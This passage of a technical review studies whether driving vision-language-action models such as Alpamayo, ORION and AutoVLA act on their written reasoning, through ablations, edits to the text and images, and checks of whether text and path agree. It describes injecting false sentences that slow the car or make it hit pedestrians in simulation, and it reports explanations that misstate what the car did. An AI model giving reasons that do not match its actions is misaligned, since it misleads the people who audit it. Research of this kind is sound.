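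The swapped decision and the mirrored history are good evidence about the fine-tuned models, but the equal scores with and without reasoning are weaker evidence than they look. Reasoning can help a driver mainly by drawing attention to things in the scene, such as a cyclist about to pull out. If a blind model does as well as a sighted one, almost nothing in the test depends on seeing the cyclist, so the test couldn't have rewarded reasoning about the cyclist. The paper partly accepts this, attributing the blind model's success to the weakness of current benchmarks and giving that as the reason for using a probe as well as a score.

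The short horizon makes the problem worse, because a three-second test would have missed most of the benefit that NVIDIA reports from explanations. In NVIDIA's ordinary scenes, explanations improved the half-billion-parameter model with route information by only 0.8 centimetres over three seconds, and by 4.0 over six. In the difficult scenes, the improvement was 2.5 centimetres over three seconds and 12.6 over six. The other traffic in DriveMind's closed-loop test also follows its recording whatever the car does, so the car cannot negotiate with other drivers at a junction.

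The choice of models also limits these experiments. All the fine-tuned models are small, and they receive the car's motion as text and write the trajectory as text. Alpamayo differs because it uses an action expert, and its training can reward agreement between its reasoning and its actions. GPT-4o is much larger but was tested only in the velocity probe. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fine-tuned larger models.

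### CogDriver's components

CogDriver, which Liu and colleagues built at Li Auto and two universities, one in Hong Kong and one in Guangzhou, gives a similar picture on a different dataset. Its training text has five parts: the surroundings, moving objects, fixed objects, reasoning and the action. The researchers removed one part at a time and tested each version on nuScenes, in an open loop:

| Part removed | Trajectory error | Collision rate |
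|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 m | 0.40% |
| Surroundings | 0.34 m | 0.37% |
| Moving objects | 0.34 m | 0.42% |
| Fixed objects | 0.34 m | 0.37% |
| Reasoning | 0.34 m | 0.43% |
| Action | 0.34 m | 0.43% |

The error was the same in every version, and the collision rates differed too little to mean much. Liu and colleagues write that descriptions of objects are critical for safety and cite the collision rate of 0.37 per cent, but their results give that rate for the versions without the surroundings or without the fixed objects.

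Removing the memory module, which tracks objects from one frame to the next and involves no text, raised the error more, from 0.34 to 0.38 metres, while the model answered questions about as well as before. The experiment never removed all the language at once, so the remaining four parts may have made up for whichever one was missing. It also has the usual weakness of nuScenes, where a planner can score well while perceiving little of the scene.

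### Detaching the language after training

Tang and colleagues suggest in their survey that text may be most useful for training a driving model, which might then not need to write out its reasoning on the road. They cite OneVL, a model that replaces written reasoning with six internal vectors. It scored 88.84 on NAVSIM and took 4.46 seconds, whereas a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds.

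Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich and BMW built a driving system, *DRIFT*, around this idea. It combines a conventional driving network, which uses a camera and lidar, with a very small language model of 135 million parameters. The language model comments on the driving, for example that the car should remain stopped because of a pedestrian. DRIFT then compresses the model's internal state for that comment into 16 vectors, which the planner can take as input.

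A second small module, called the surrogate, learns to predict the same 16 vectors directly from the driving network's representation of the road. The planner trains only with the surrogate's vectors, but it can use either set. Engineers can therefore switch the language model on and off in a moving car without changing anything else, which makes for a much cleaner comparison than training two models.

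On Bench2Drive, DRIFT gave these average results over three runs:

| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Trained without any language | 95.45 |
| Trained with language, language model off | 95.97 |
| Language model on at every frame | 96.06 |
| Language model on at every second frame | 97.03 |

Running the language model on every frame added almost nothing, while running it on half of them added about one point, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 2.0. But Aghajanzadeh and colleagues chose that rate after trying several on the same benchmark, and they describe the gain as only indicative. It's also strange that the planner benefited more from comments on half the frames than on all of them. The researchers suggest that the language model captures more of the scene, while the surrogate is steadier.

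Most of the gain came from unprotected left turns. On 15 routes with such a turn, the score rose from 84.5 to 96.9, which accounts for about 0.85 of the 1.06-point gain across the benchmark's 220 routes. Supporters of using language would expect it to help here, because the car has to judge what oncoming drivers will do. However, the sample is small, and the routes were picked out afterwards.

The benefit from training is equally modest. Brief training on questions about driving scenes raised the score by half a point. In scenes with pedestrians and cyclists, it raised the score from 94.1 to 97.8, and collisions with pedestrians fell from seven to two. In one example, the network detected a crossing pedestrian clearly with this training but barely without it. However, the extra stage also included more training on ordinary perception tasks, which could account for some of the improvement.

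Running the language model while driving made almost no difference to DRIFT's scores on tests based on real recordings. DRIFT scored 89.5 in AlpaSim with or without it, and 87.3 with it and 87.4 without it on NAVSIM. On a small computer of the sort that fits in a car, running the language model increased the time for one decision from 35 to 172 milliseconds.

DRIFT still drives with some trace of language when "off", because the surrogate learned to imitate the language model's vectors. The results show only that the car doesn't need to produce the words. SimLingo is a simpler case because it has a separate version without any language. That version scores 85.9 on Bench2Drive, about the same as the full model's 85.1.

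Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also trained a version of DRIFT whose planner receives nothing from the language model. They checked how often the language model's comments matched the car's changes of speed. In normal DRIFT with the language model always on, the two agreed 93.2 per cent of the time. They still agreed 87.2 per cent of the time in the disconnected version, because the planner and the language model had learned from the same expert driver.

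## Experiments that alter the reasoning or the scene

To test whether a model's path depends on what its reasoning text means, researchers take one trained model, change a single thing in one scene, and compare the new path with the old one. Comparing a model that writes reasoning text with one that doesn't can't answer this question, because it only shows whether the text is useful.

Suppose a model writes that it will stop for a pedestrian, and plans a stop. Researchers can leave the camera images unchanged, replace the sentence with one about a clear road, and have the model plan from there. If the path still ends in a stop, the original sentence did not produce it. Researchers can also erase the pedestrian from the images and run the model again from the start. If the pedestrian was the reason for the stop, both the text and the path should change.

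The first experiment changes only the text. The second changes only the images, and the model then writes new text and plans a new path. Both experiments leave the ego state unchanged.

Song and colleagues relied mainly on comparing models they trained with and without reasoning. Several later studies intervened on finished models, most of them built by other developers.

### Five edits and a paraphrase

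Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, tested four driving VLAs: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM. They ran the two Alpamayo models, and AutoVLA again, on 349 real driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. They edited each model's own text in five ways:

- **Deletion** leaves no text at all.
- **Filler** replaces the text with dots and line breaks of the same length.
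- **Swap** puts in the decision sentence from another scene.
- **Reversal** has a language model rewrite the decision, so that a nudge to the left around a truck on the right becomes a nudge to the right around a truck on the left.
- **Negation** uses a fixed template. Where the car was going to stop for a pedestrian, the path ahead is now clear and there is no need to stop.

A path can shift even when only the wording changes, because every token a model reads alters its calculations slightly. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. If $D$ is the average distance between two paths, the effect of edit $T$ in scene $s$ is

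$$\Delta_T(s) = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

where $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path the model plans from its own unedited text. If a reversal moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3, the effect would be 0.6 metres. It can also be negative.

For scale, they measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked its cameras. These are the averages in metres:

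| Edit | AutoVLA, DriveLM | ORION, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.450 | 0.178 | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Filler | 0.393 | 0.194 | 0.440 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Swap | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Reversal | 0.196 | −0.018 | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Negation | 0.016 | 0.107 | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Blank cameras | 2.37 | 2.41 | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

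The largest effect of changed meaning, as a share of the camera effect, is the reversal for Alpamayo 1.5:

$$\frac{0.639}{3.28} \approx 0.19$$

Contradicting the model's decision moved its path about a fifth as far as blocking its visual input did. Manalu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's reasoning and actions are only weakly linked.

The ratio is hard to interpret, though. A car with blank cameras is in a situation it should never meet, so 3.28 metres is not a natural unit for measuring how much the model uses vision. The size of a full response also depends on the decision. If the model switches from nudging half a metre left to nudging half a metre right, the path moves by one metre at most. A car braking from 10 m/s at 2 m/s² stops after 25 metres, while one that carries on at 10 m/s covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans ahead, so switching from stopping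 to carrying on moves the endpoint by 39 metres. An average shift of 0.639 metres could therefore mean near-complete compliance in the first kind of scene and almost none in the second. The measure also ignores direction, so the path may not even have moved towards the new decision.

For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the reasoning text or replacing it with dots had an average effect of 15.65 per cent of the camera effect, while changing its meaning had an effect of only 3.26 per cent. Reversing ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Both models seem to need something where the reasoning goes, but to depend much less on its content.

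The edits differ in how much they change, which weakens that comparison. Deletion and filler remove all the reasoning, but the edits of meaning change only the block that justifies the action in AutoVLA and the justification that follows the recommended action in ORION. The rest of what these two models wrote about the scene could still support the original path. The Alpamayo models write a single sentence, and the edits of meaning changed all of it.

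Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but each of the three false sentences moved the path by about half a metre or more. If the true sentence mostly repeats what the model can already get from the images, removing it will barely change the path. A false sentence adds something the images don't contain, so its influence becomes visible. An experiment that only removes text can therefore miss the text's influence on the path.

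Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to the reversal but hardly at all to the swap or the negation. Manalu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to Alpamayo 1.5's reinforcement learning. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer backbone, which may explain part of the difference.

### Erasing the object

For the second experiment, Manalu and colleagues had to edit video from several cameras without leaving clues. Software first picked out the object that the model's text gave as its reason. Separate programs then found that object in the images, traced its outline, and followed the outline from frame to frame. People corrected the outlines by hand.

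They compared three programs for filling in the background, and five annotators rated the results out of five. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, largely because it also removes shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers still discarded scenes that showed traces of the removed object, such as the red glow of a car's tail lights. That left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

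The models' new text never treated the erased object as still present. This suggests the text depended on the scene, since a model that had merely memorised likely reasons might have kept citing a pedestrian who was no longer there. The planned paths responded less consistently. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

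Manalu and colleagues inspected every pair of outputs by hand, but they don't report how often the path and the new text disagreed. Their result therefore shows that such disagreements occur, but not how common they are. The ego state also makes these cases harder to interpret. If the car was already slowing for the pedestrian, its recent motion still shows it slowing after the pedestrian is removed from the scene, and a model that extrapolates from that motion will keep braking.

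*ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts hazards into recorded scenes. When the hazard was a stationary car in the path, Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary only 33 per cent of the time, and Alpamayo 2 only 24 per cent. Yet even when they crashed, the two models cut the impact speed by up to 10.25 and 8.49 km/h respectively. They reacted to the obstacle more often than they described it correctly.

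Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 recognised a pedestrian standing in the lane at similar rates, 60 and 56 per cent. With two seconds to go, however, the benchmark's measure of safety improved by 35.7 percentage points for Alpamayo 1.5 and only 15.9 for Alpamayo 2. The models braked very differently despite their similar recognition rates, so something other than their descriptions of the pedestrian determined how hard they braked.

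### Left, right and the bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked, without any editing, which side a model's path ended on in scenes where its text committed it to moving left or right.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% |

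For the Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the side of the path no better than chance. The median endpoints of "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 metres apart for AutoVLA on DriveLM, but 0.27 metres for Alpamayo-R1 and 0.01 metres for Alpamayo 1.5.

This looks damning, but the curve of the road could distort it. The check uses the sideways position of the endpoint, and a car that simply follows a bend ends up to one side of where it was pointing. For a path of length $s$ on a bend of radius $R$, the sideways shift is roughly

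$$\frac{s^2}{2R}$$

At 10 m/s, a 6.4-second path is 64 metres long. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, following the lane takes the car about 4.1 metres to the right. If the model steers the car one metre to the left around a parked van, as its text describes, the path still ends 3.1 metres to the right and counts as a contradiction.

Bends in the road explain the low percentages better than they explain the missing gap between the medians. Left-hand and right-hand bends should roughly cancel out over 155 scenes, which would make a one- or two-metre gap harder to see but probably not erase it. The gap would disappear if the car moved aside and returned to the middle of its lane before the endpoint, and a car can easily pass a parked van and do this within 6.4 seconds.

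Road curvature may also make AutoVLA's text and path appear more closely linked than they are. The model receives a driving instruction, which the researchers derived for PhysicalAI-AV by the method AutoVLA's developers used for nuScenes. Winter and colleagues found that 44 per cent of the commonly used "left" and "right" commands in nuScenes match no turn at a junction. Many seem to describe a bend in the road. If the instruction is "left" because the road curves left, the model can write "left" and steer left without its path depending on its text. This explanation is consistent with the finding that AutoVLA responds little when the meaning of its text is edited.

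A fairer check would measure the path's offset from the centre of the lane at the point where it strays furthest. Another would compare the paths that Manalu and colleagues already have from the original and the reversed text in the same scene. The road bends identically in both cases, so the sideways difference between the two paths would show whether the path moved in the new direction.

### False warnings in a moving car

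Nguyen and colleagues at Uber overwrote the text that three of the same models produced while driving in CARLA. As a control, they first removed each model's own text and put it back by the same method. The Alpamayo paths did not change and ORION's moved by less than two millimetres, so any larger effect had to come from the new words.

When Alpamayo 1.5 was given the sentence "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" on an empty city street, the distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by 0.35 metres on average. A similar sentence about a stationary car reduced the distance by 0.39 metres, and one about a clear road increased it by 0.08 metres. All three changes were in the direction the words implied. Alpamayo-R1 responded far less, by 0.04 and 0.07 metres for the two warnings.

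Those changes were to single plans, but they added up when the researchers inserted the sentence about the stationary car at every step and let the model drive. Each plan started from the lower speed that the previous one had left, and after 5.9 seconds the car was 20.1 metres behind its normal position. On a suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5's own text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the car got stuck in all four runs, but it finished all four when that text was replaced with a sentence about a clear road.

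Nguyen and colleagues then tested text that falsely described the road as clear when there was an obstacle ahead. The car stopped every time without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the model stopped in every run, whatever the text was. They conclude that the text can override the cameras when an obstacle is hard to see but not when it dominates the view.

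These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real video, and CARLA's artificial images may weaken the influence of visual input on the model's driving. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call their figures upper bounds.

ORION has no such excuse, because its training data come from CARLA. Its responses make no sense as responses to meaning:

| Text given to ORION on the empty city street | Change in distance planned over 3 seconds |
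|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane, slow down and stop | +0.19 m |
| Red light, slow down and stop | +0.22 m |
| Its own text from a moment when it braked | −0.43 m |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", three times in each answer | +0.23 m |
| The word "depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m |

Warnings of a pedestrian or a red light made ORION plan to travel farther, and raised its average speed when driving from 6.5 to about 8.2 m/s. Shuffling the words of a text that slowed the car barely changed the text's effect, while repeating one meaningless word slowed the car more than any warning did. So the text does affect ORION's path, but through some quirk of its training. This agrees with the KAIST results, in which ORION's path depended more on the presence of text than on its meaning.

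### Why two studies seem to disagree

Chembu and colleagues ran a similar experiment for *CausalDriveBench* and found that changing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning had no effect on the car's path. In a scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light, they replaced the model's reasoning with five incompatible versions, which called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking at a red light, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. They plotted the five resulting paths with the model's cameras and motion history switched on or off. If the reasoning had controlled the car's path, the five paths would have differed.

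Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed close together in every setting. OpenREAD, another driving VLA, also produced paths that were close together whenever it had camera images. Its paths began to spread when the researchers masked the images, and spread further when they masked the motion history too. Without the images, two general VLMs mostly produced meaningless or near-zero paths.

Winter and colleagues report the opposite for GridDriver. Their model can write its explanation either before or after the plan, and they trained it on both orders equally. For this experiment they put the text first, replaced it, and measured the change in the length of the three-second plan. They did this with and without the car's own motion as an explicit input:

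| Text placed before the plan | Frames | With ego state | Without ego state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian warning, pedestrian present | 578 | −0.46 m | −0.78 m |
| Pedestrian warning, no pedestrian | 2,113 | −0.49 m | −0.74 m |
| "Road ahead is free", road free | 493 | +0.64 m | +0.39 m |
| "Road ahead is free", road blocked | 386 | +0.55 m | +0.21 m |

They conclude that text placed before the plan steers it. Navigation commands also changed the plan. Reversing a turn command shifted it sideways by 0.65 metres towards the new side, or 0.52 metres without the ego state. A command to turn where there was no junction shifted it by only about 0.13 metres, so the road layout limited the response but did not prevent it.

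GridDriver responds partly to the presence of a sentence, regardless of what it says. A generic sentence lengthened a stationary car's plan by 0.96 metres, more than "Road ahead is free" did. Winter and colleagues suspect this is because explanations in the training data often appear just as a car gets a cue to set off. That does not explain the effect of hazard warnings as easily, since they shorten the plan.

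Chembu and colleagues used one scene and judged the plots by eye, while Winter and colleagues averaged over hundreds or thousands of frames. A half-metre shift is easy to detect in an average of 2,691 frames, but hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long. The models were also trained differently. GridDriver's training text came from rules applied to the correct positions of other road users and the car's actual motion, so relying on whatever text came first would have helped its planner during training.

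The measured effects are closer than the conclusions. If the end of a plan lasting $t$ seconds shifts by $d$ metres, that is equivalent to a constant change in acceleration of $2d/t^2$:

| Experiment | Shift at the end of the plan | Duration | Equivalent change in acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridDriver, pedestrian warning | 0.48 m | 3 s | 0.11 m/s² |
| Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA, pedestrian warning | 0.35 m | 2 s | 0.17 m/s² |
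| Alpamayo 1.5 on real video, reversed decision | 2.09 m | 6.4 s | 0.10 m/s² |

The last row is only a rough equivalent, because that shift includes sideways movement and leaves out the effect of a paraphrase. But all three values are between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s², whereas a driver who believed a pedestrian was in the lane would brake at 2 or 3 m/s². One group can fairly say that the text steers the plan, and another that the two are weakly coupled.

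The remaining result is that Alpamayo 1.5's paths were bunched together when the model had no images or motion history. Under those conditions, even a weak influence from the replacement text should show. However, Chembu and colleagues describe no check that this text reached the part of the model that plans the path, such as the one Nguyen and colleagues made. Manalu and colleagues found an effect on the same model across 349 events, and Nguyen and colleagues found one on two roads. The result from a single scene is much weaker evidence, and Chembu and colleagues limit their main claim to four models on that scene.

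### When a good driver should ignore the text

All the experiments that overwrite text face the same objection. A good driver who sees a stopped lorry brakes even if a passenger calls out that the road is clear. A model whose path stays the same when a false sentence is inserted may likewise be responding correctly to the scene, in which case the result is no reason to distrust its normal explanations.

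If this explanation is right, the models should discount text that the cameras contradict and use it otherwise. OpenREAD's paths fit this prediction, since they responded to the text only when the model could not see, though only in one scene. Alpamayo 1.5 fits it in part, because it stopped for the car that filled the lane but not for most of the pedestrians.

The other results don't fit the explanation that the models sensibly overrule false statements. GridDriver shortened its plan as much for an imaginary pedestrian as for a real one. With the ego state, "Road ahead is free" had nearly as much effect when the road was blocked as when it was free. Without the ego state, the effect on a blocked road was about half as large, so the scene had some influence. ORION fits the explanation least, because it slowed down in response to the word "depicts".

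Seo and Joa tested directly whether Alpamayo 1.5 gives its text the right amount of weight. At each of the small steps in which the action expert builds a path, they computed the predicted direction twice, with the sentence and without it, and combined the two:

$$v = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

A weight $w$ of 1 gives the original model, 0 removes the sentence's influence on the path, and 0.5 halves it. They also trained a small controller to choose $w$ afresh at each step. In AlpaSim, with one run per scene:

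| Weight on the text | Scenes passed, of 300 | Collisions that were the car's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 (original) | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

In an open-loop test on 358 other scenes, halving the weight reduced a measure of distance from the recorded path by 10.3 per cent, and removing the text reduced it by 3.3 per cent. In one scene, the model's sentence recommended a lane change that was not possible on that road, and the original model followed the recommendation and departed from the recorded path.

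The differences in passed scenes are modest, but they are in the same direction as the differences in pedestrian crashes. Alpamayo 1.5 does better with its text than without it, and better still when something outside the model controls how much the text influences its driving. So the model does not already have a good driver's skill of discounting only the false sentences. The objection is logically valid, but it describes few of the models so far.

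If a model's planned path stays the same when its written reasoning is changed, whether the explanation is unfaithful depends on how we define faithfulness. Under Foutter and colleagues' strict definition, the text must fully determine the decision. If researchers replace "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, whatever the cameras show. A path that does not change fails this test, but so would any model that checks the road again after writing its reasons, which most people would want a car to do.

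If a faithful explanation only has to name the factors that produced the decision, insensitivity to edited text is much weaker evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. A model might brake because of a pedestrian in the images and separately write a true sentence about that pedestrian. Overwriting the sentence would not change the decision, even though the sentence was correct. Insensitivity does show that the decision didn't come from the written reasoning, so correcting the car's sentences as it drives would not make it safer.

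Sensitivity to these changes doesn't prove that a model's explanations are faithful. Alpamayo 1.5 slows down for an injected pedestrian, but when it slows down without one, its explanation may omit the main cause, such as that the car was already slowing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a strong link from text to path also creates a risk, because mistakes in the model's text can then affect its braking.

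Researchers have to change the cited cause to test whether an explanation gives the real reason for a driving decision. Erasing the cited object is a suitable test, but it needs a comparison. Researchers could erase a pedestrian cited in the explanation from one version of a scene and an uncited parked car of similar size from another, then measure how far the planned path moves each time. They would also have to change the self-driving car's recorded motion so that it no longer shows the car braking for the erased pedestrian.

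## Comparisons of what the model says with what it does

Checking whether a model's text and its planned path describe the same manoeuvre is much easier than editing the text or the camera images. This check can't show what caused the path. But if a model writes that the car will brake and then plans to speed up, its explanation is wrong whatever the cause.

### A thousand rare scenes

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, made this comparison for ten models. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 nine-second scenarios recorded over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. They kept 400 for testing. They looked for road closures, accidents, roadworks, snow, heavy rain, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Ordinary traffic makes the comparison too easy, because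 almost any text agrees with almost any path when the car only has to carry on.

Each scenario has video from six cameras and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right". In some scenarios, the car can't follow the instruction, for example because of oncoming traffic. The model plans five seconds of driving, and the researchers compare four actions: steering and acceleration over the first three seconds, and both again over the last two.

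To find an action in the text, a small embedding model turns the relevant passage into a vector $z$. A program then picks the action $c$ whose reference vector $\mu_c$ points in the most similar direction:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c} \cos(z, \mu_c)$$

There are five choices for steering, from "steer to the left" to "steer to the right", and five for acceleration, from strong braking to strong acceleration.

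A second program uses fixed limits to classify the path as an action. For steering, it measures the sideways distance between the end of the path and a straight line along the car's initial heading. At average speeds up to 60 km/h, less than 0.5 metres counts as straight, 0.5 to 1.5 metres as slight steering, and anything more as full steering. An average acceleration within 0.6 m/s² of zero counts as keeping the same speed, and 2.5 m/s² or more counts as strong. At higher speeds, the steering limits tighten to 0.2 and 0.6 metres, and the acceleration limits widen to 1.2 and 5 m/s².

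Wagner and colleagues also scored each path from 0 to 10 by comparing it with several reference paths. A path like the expert driver's gets up to 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction up to 4. Leaving the road gets 1 and a crash gets 0. A path that resembles none of the references gets 3.5, and jerky or winding paths can lose up to two points. On recordings from CARLA, these scores had a correlation of 0.59 with closed-loop driving scores, compared with −0.45 for displacement error. The new score is therefore the better predictor of closed-loop driving scores, though still a rough one.

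Finally, the researchers turned the four actions in each model's text into a path of its own, using a simple model of a moving car, and scored that path too. The last column of the table covers scenarios in which the text and the planned path disagreed. It gives the share in which the path built from the text scored higher, leaving out ties:

| Model | All four actions agree | Score, planned path | Score, path built from text | Text wins |
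|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86.0% |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80.0% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46.2% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 14.0% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 37.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 75.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 67.9% |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 67.6% |
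| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85.1% |

The first four models are driving models, the next three are for robots in general, and the last three are general-purpose. The models' plans fully matched their text in 3 to 50 per cent of scenarios. Alpamayo 2 Super planned best, but its plan fully matched its text in only 14 per cent. When the general-purpose models wrote in Spanish or Chinese, their rates were similar, at 21 to 42 per cent.

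### How strict the comparison is

The low rates come partly from requiring all four actions to match. Alpamayo 1.5's text and path agreed on 61 per cent of individual actions. If each action matched independently at that rate, all four would match in $0.61^4$, or about 14 per cent, of scenarios.

The method also suits some models better than others. Wagner and colleagues gave the robot and general-purpose models a list of permitted actions and asked for one of each kind in each period. The Alpamayo models instead wrote their usual short explanation, which may describe only the car keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. Such an explanation doesn't mention steering, but the formula always picks an action because "not stated" is not among the choices. The researchers tested the program on paraphrases and found it reliable, with an average score of 0.95 out of 1, but these were short phrases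 such as "speed up a little", each naming a single action.

Bends are a problem here too, as they were in Manalu and colleagues' check of left and right. A car at 110 km/h covers about 92 metres in three seconds. On a motorway bend with a radius of five kilometres, which a driver would hardly notice, following the lane over that distance moves the car 0.8 metres to one side. The program labels this as full steering, so a sentence about keeping in lane would probably count as a mismatch.

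People who read Alpamayo 1.5's text found much more agreement. In *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), annotators removed explanations that were false, unsafe or illogical, then compared 100 of the remaining ones with the paths the model planned in AlpaSim. They judged that the path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 cases and did something else in the other 26. The scenes differed from those in KITScenes LongTail, but the 16 per cent found there is probably too low as an estimate of how often a reader would say that Alpamayo 1.5's path matches its text.

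### When the text has the better plan

In one of Wagner and colleagues' examples, the model writes that the right side of the lane is closed ahead and that the car should slow down and steer slightly left, but its path goes straight at the same speed. The text is better than the path here. Wagner and colleagues describe eight of the ten models as "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder", and in those eight the text was better in most disagreements.

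Some of this advantage may come from the program that turned the text into a path. The researchers had tuned it on expert drives from the same dataset, so it could turn a description of slight braking into a sensible amount of braking. The general-purpose models had to write out 25 pairs of coordinates. AutoVLA's planned paths were off by an average of 22 metres, and almost any reasonable path would improve on that. A fairer test would take the four actions from each model's planned path and run them through the same program, so that any remaining advantage for the text would come from better decisions.

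For the two Alpamayo models, the same program may have made the text look worse than it is. When Wagner and colleagues reduced the expert driver's path to four actions and rebuilt it from them, the rebuilt path scored only 5.93 out of 10. Four coarse actions lose a lot of detail even when they are all correct. Alpamayo 2 Super's drop from 5.06 to 4.69 could come from that loss as much as from bad decisions in its text.

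Even so, for most of these models, the text seems to contain useful knowledge about the road that the path doesn't use. The text matches the path less often than it would if the model wrote it only to justify the path, and it contains a better action more often than it would if it had nothing to do with the scene. This supports the claim about common sense more than the claim about explanation. After a crash, an investigator could learn from such text that the model had recognised the closed lane, but the text would misstate what the car did and wouldn't explain why the car drove straight on.

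### Removing and garbling the text

Wagner and colleagues then tested four of the models without their reasoning. They hid the reasoning text from the path planner in the two Alpamayo models, and stopped AutoVLA and OneVL from producing any. The scores barely changed. Alpamayo 1.5 gained 0.12 points, AutoVLA 0.16 and Alpamayo 2 Super 0.04, while OneVL lost 0.06.

The researchers also garbled the Alpamayo models' text by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a language model more likely to choose improbable tokens. At a temperature of 1.5, the explanations turned into fragments of words, symbols and characters from several writing systems. Agreement between the text and the planned path fell sharply, but the planning scores fell much less, so the models still planned mostly sensible paths after writing nonsense.

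These tests measure how good the plans were on average, not how far each plan moved. A plan could shift by half a metre and keep the same score. Nonsense is also easier to ignore than a clear false statement. In Manalu and colleagues' experiment, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's sentence hardly mattered, but reversing its meaning did. The two studies are consistent if the model relies mostly on the images but still gives some weight to a sentence that makes sense.

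OneVL shows that a model's text can match its driving without influencing it. The model plans its path from internal vectors, and a separate decoder writes the text, which never reaches the planner. The text and the path still agreed on all four actions in 39 per cent of scenarios, more than twice the rate for either Alpamayo model.

### Do reasoning models handle rare scenes better?

Wagner and colleagues conclude that they do. Of the models that don't write reasoning, UniAD scored 3.29 on the rare scenes, DMAD 3.52 and Epona 2.74. OneVL and the two Alpamayo models scored higher, from 3.91 to 5.06.

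This is relevant to the first claim, about unusual situations, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. AutoVLA writes reasoning and scored 3.13, below both UniAD and DMAD. The amount of training data also differs, since NVIDIA trained both Alpamayo models on at least 80,000 hours of driving, while all of nuScenes, the dataset UniAD learned from, lasts less than six hours.

The removal test is also evidence against the idea that these models lead because they write the text. Without access to the text, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 4.81 and Alpamayo 2 Super 5.10, still well ahead of every model that doesn't reason. Learning from explanations during training may have helped them, but so may the extra driving data, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

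None of the models did very well. Wagner and colleagues note that average scores are around 4, the score for ignoring the instruction, and infer that the typical path is safe but does the wrong manoeuvre. But a mixture of excellent and terrible paths could also average 4. The median for both Alpamayo models was 3.5, the score for a path that resembles none of the references, and such a path may be unsafe.

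### A formal definition of faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues define what it would take for agreement between text and path to reflect a causal link. Their reasoning text has three parts: a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a high-level decision ($z_3$). In a faithful model, these form a chain from the observation $o$ to the path $a$:

$$o \rightarrow z_1 \rightarrow z_2 \rightarrow z_3 \rightarrow a$$

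Each link depends only on the one before it. The decision comes from the justification alone, and the path from the decision alone.

They call a model *mechanistically faithful* if it behaves this way when someone overwrites part of its text. Suppose a researcher replaces part $k$ with a different text, $z_k'$. The model must then satisfy

$$P(a \mid \mathrm{do}(z_k'),\, o,\, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}) = \sum_{z_K} P(z_K \mid z_k')\, P(a \mid z_K)$$

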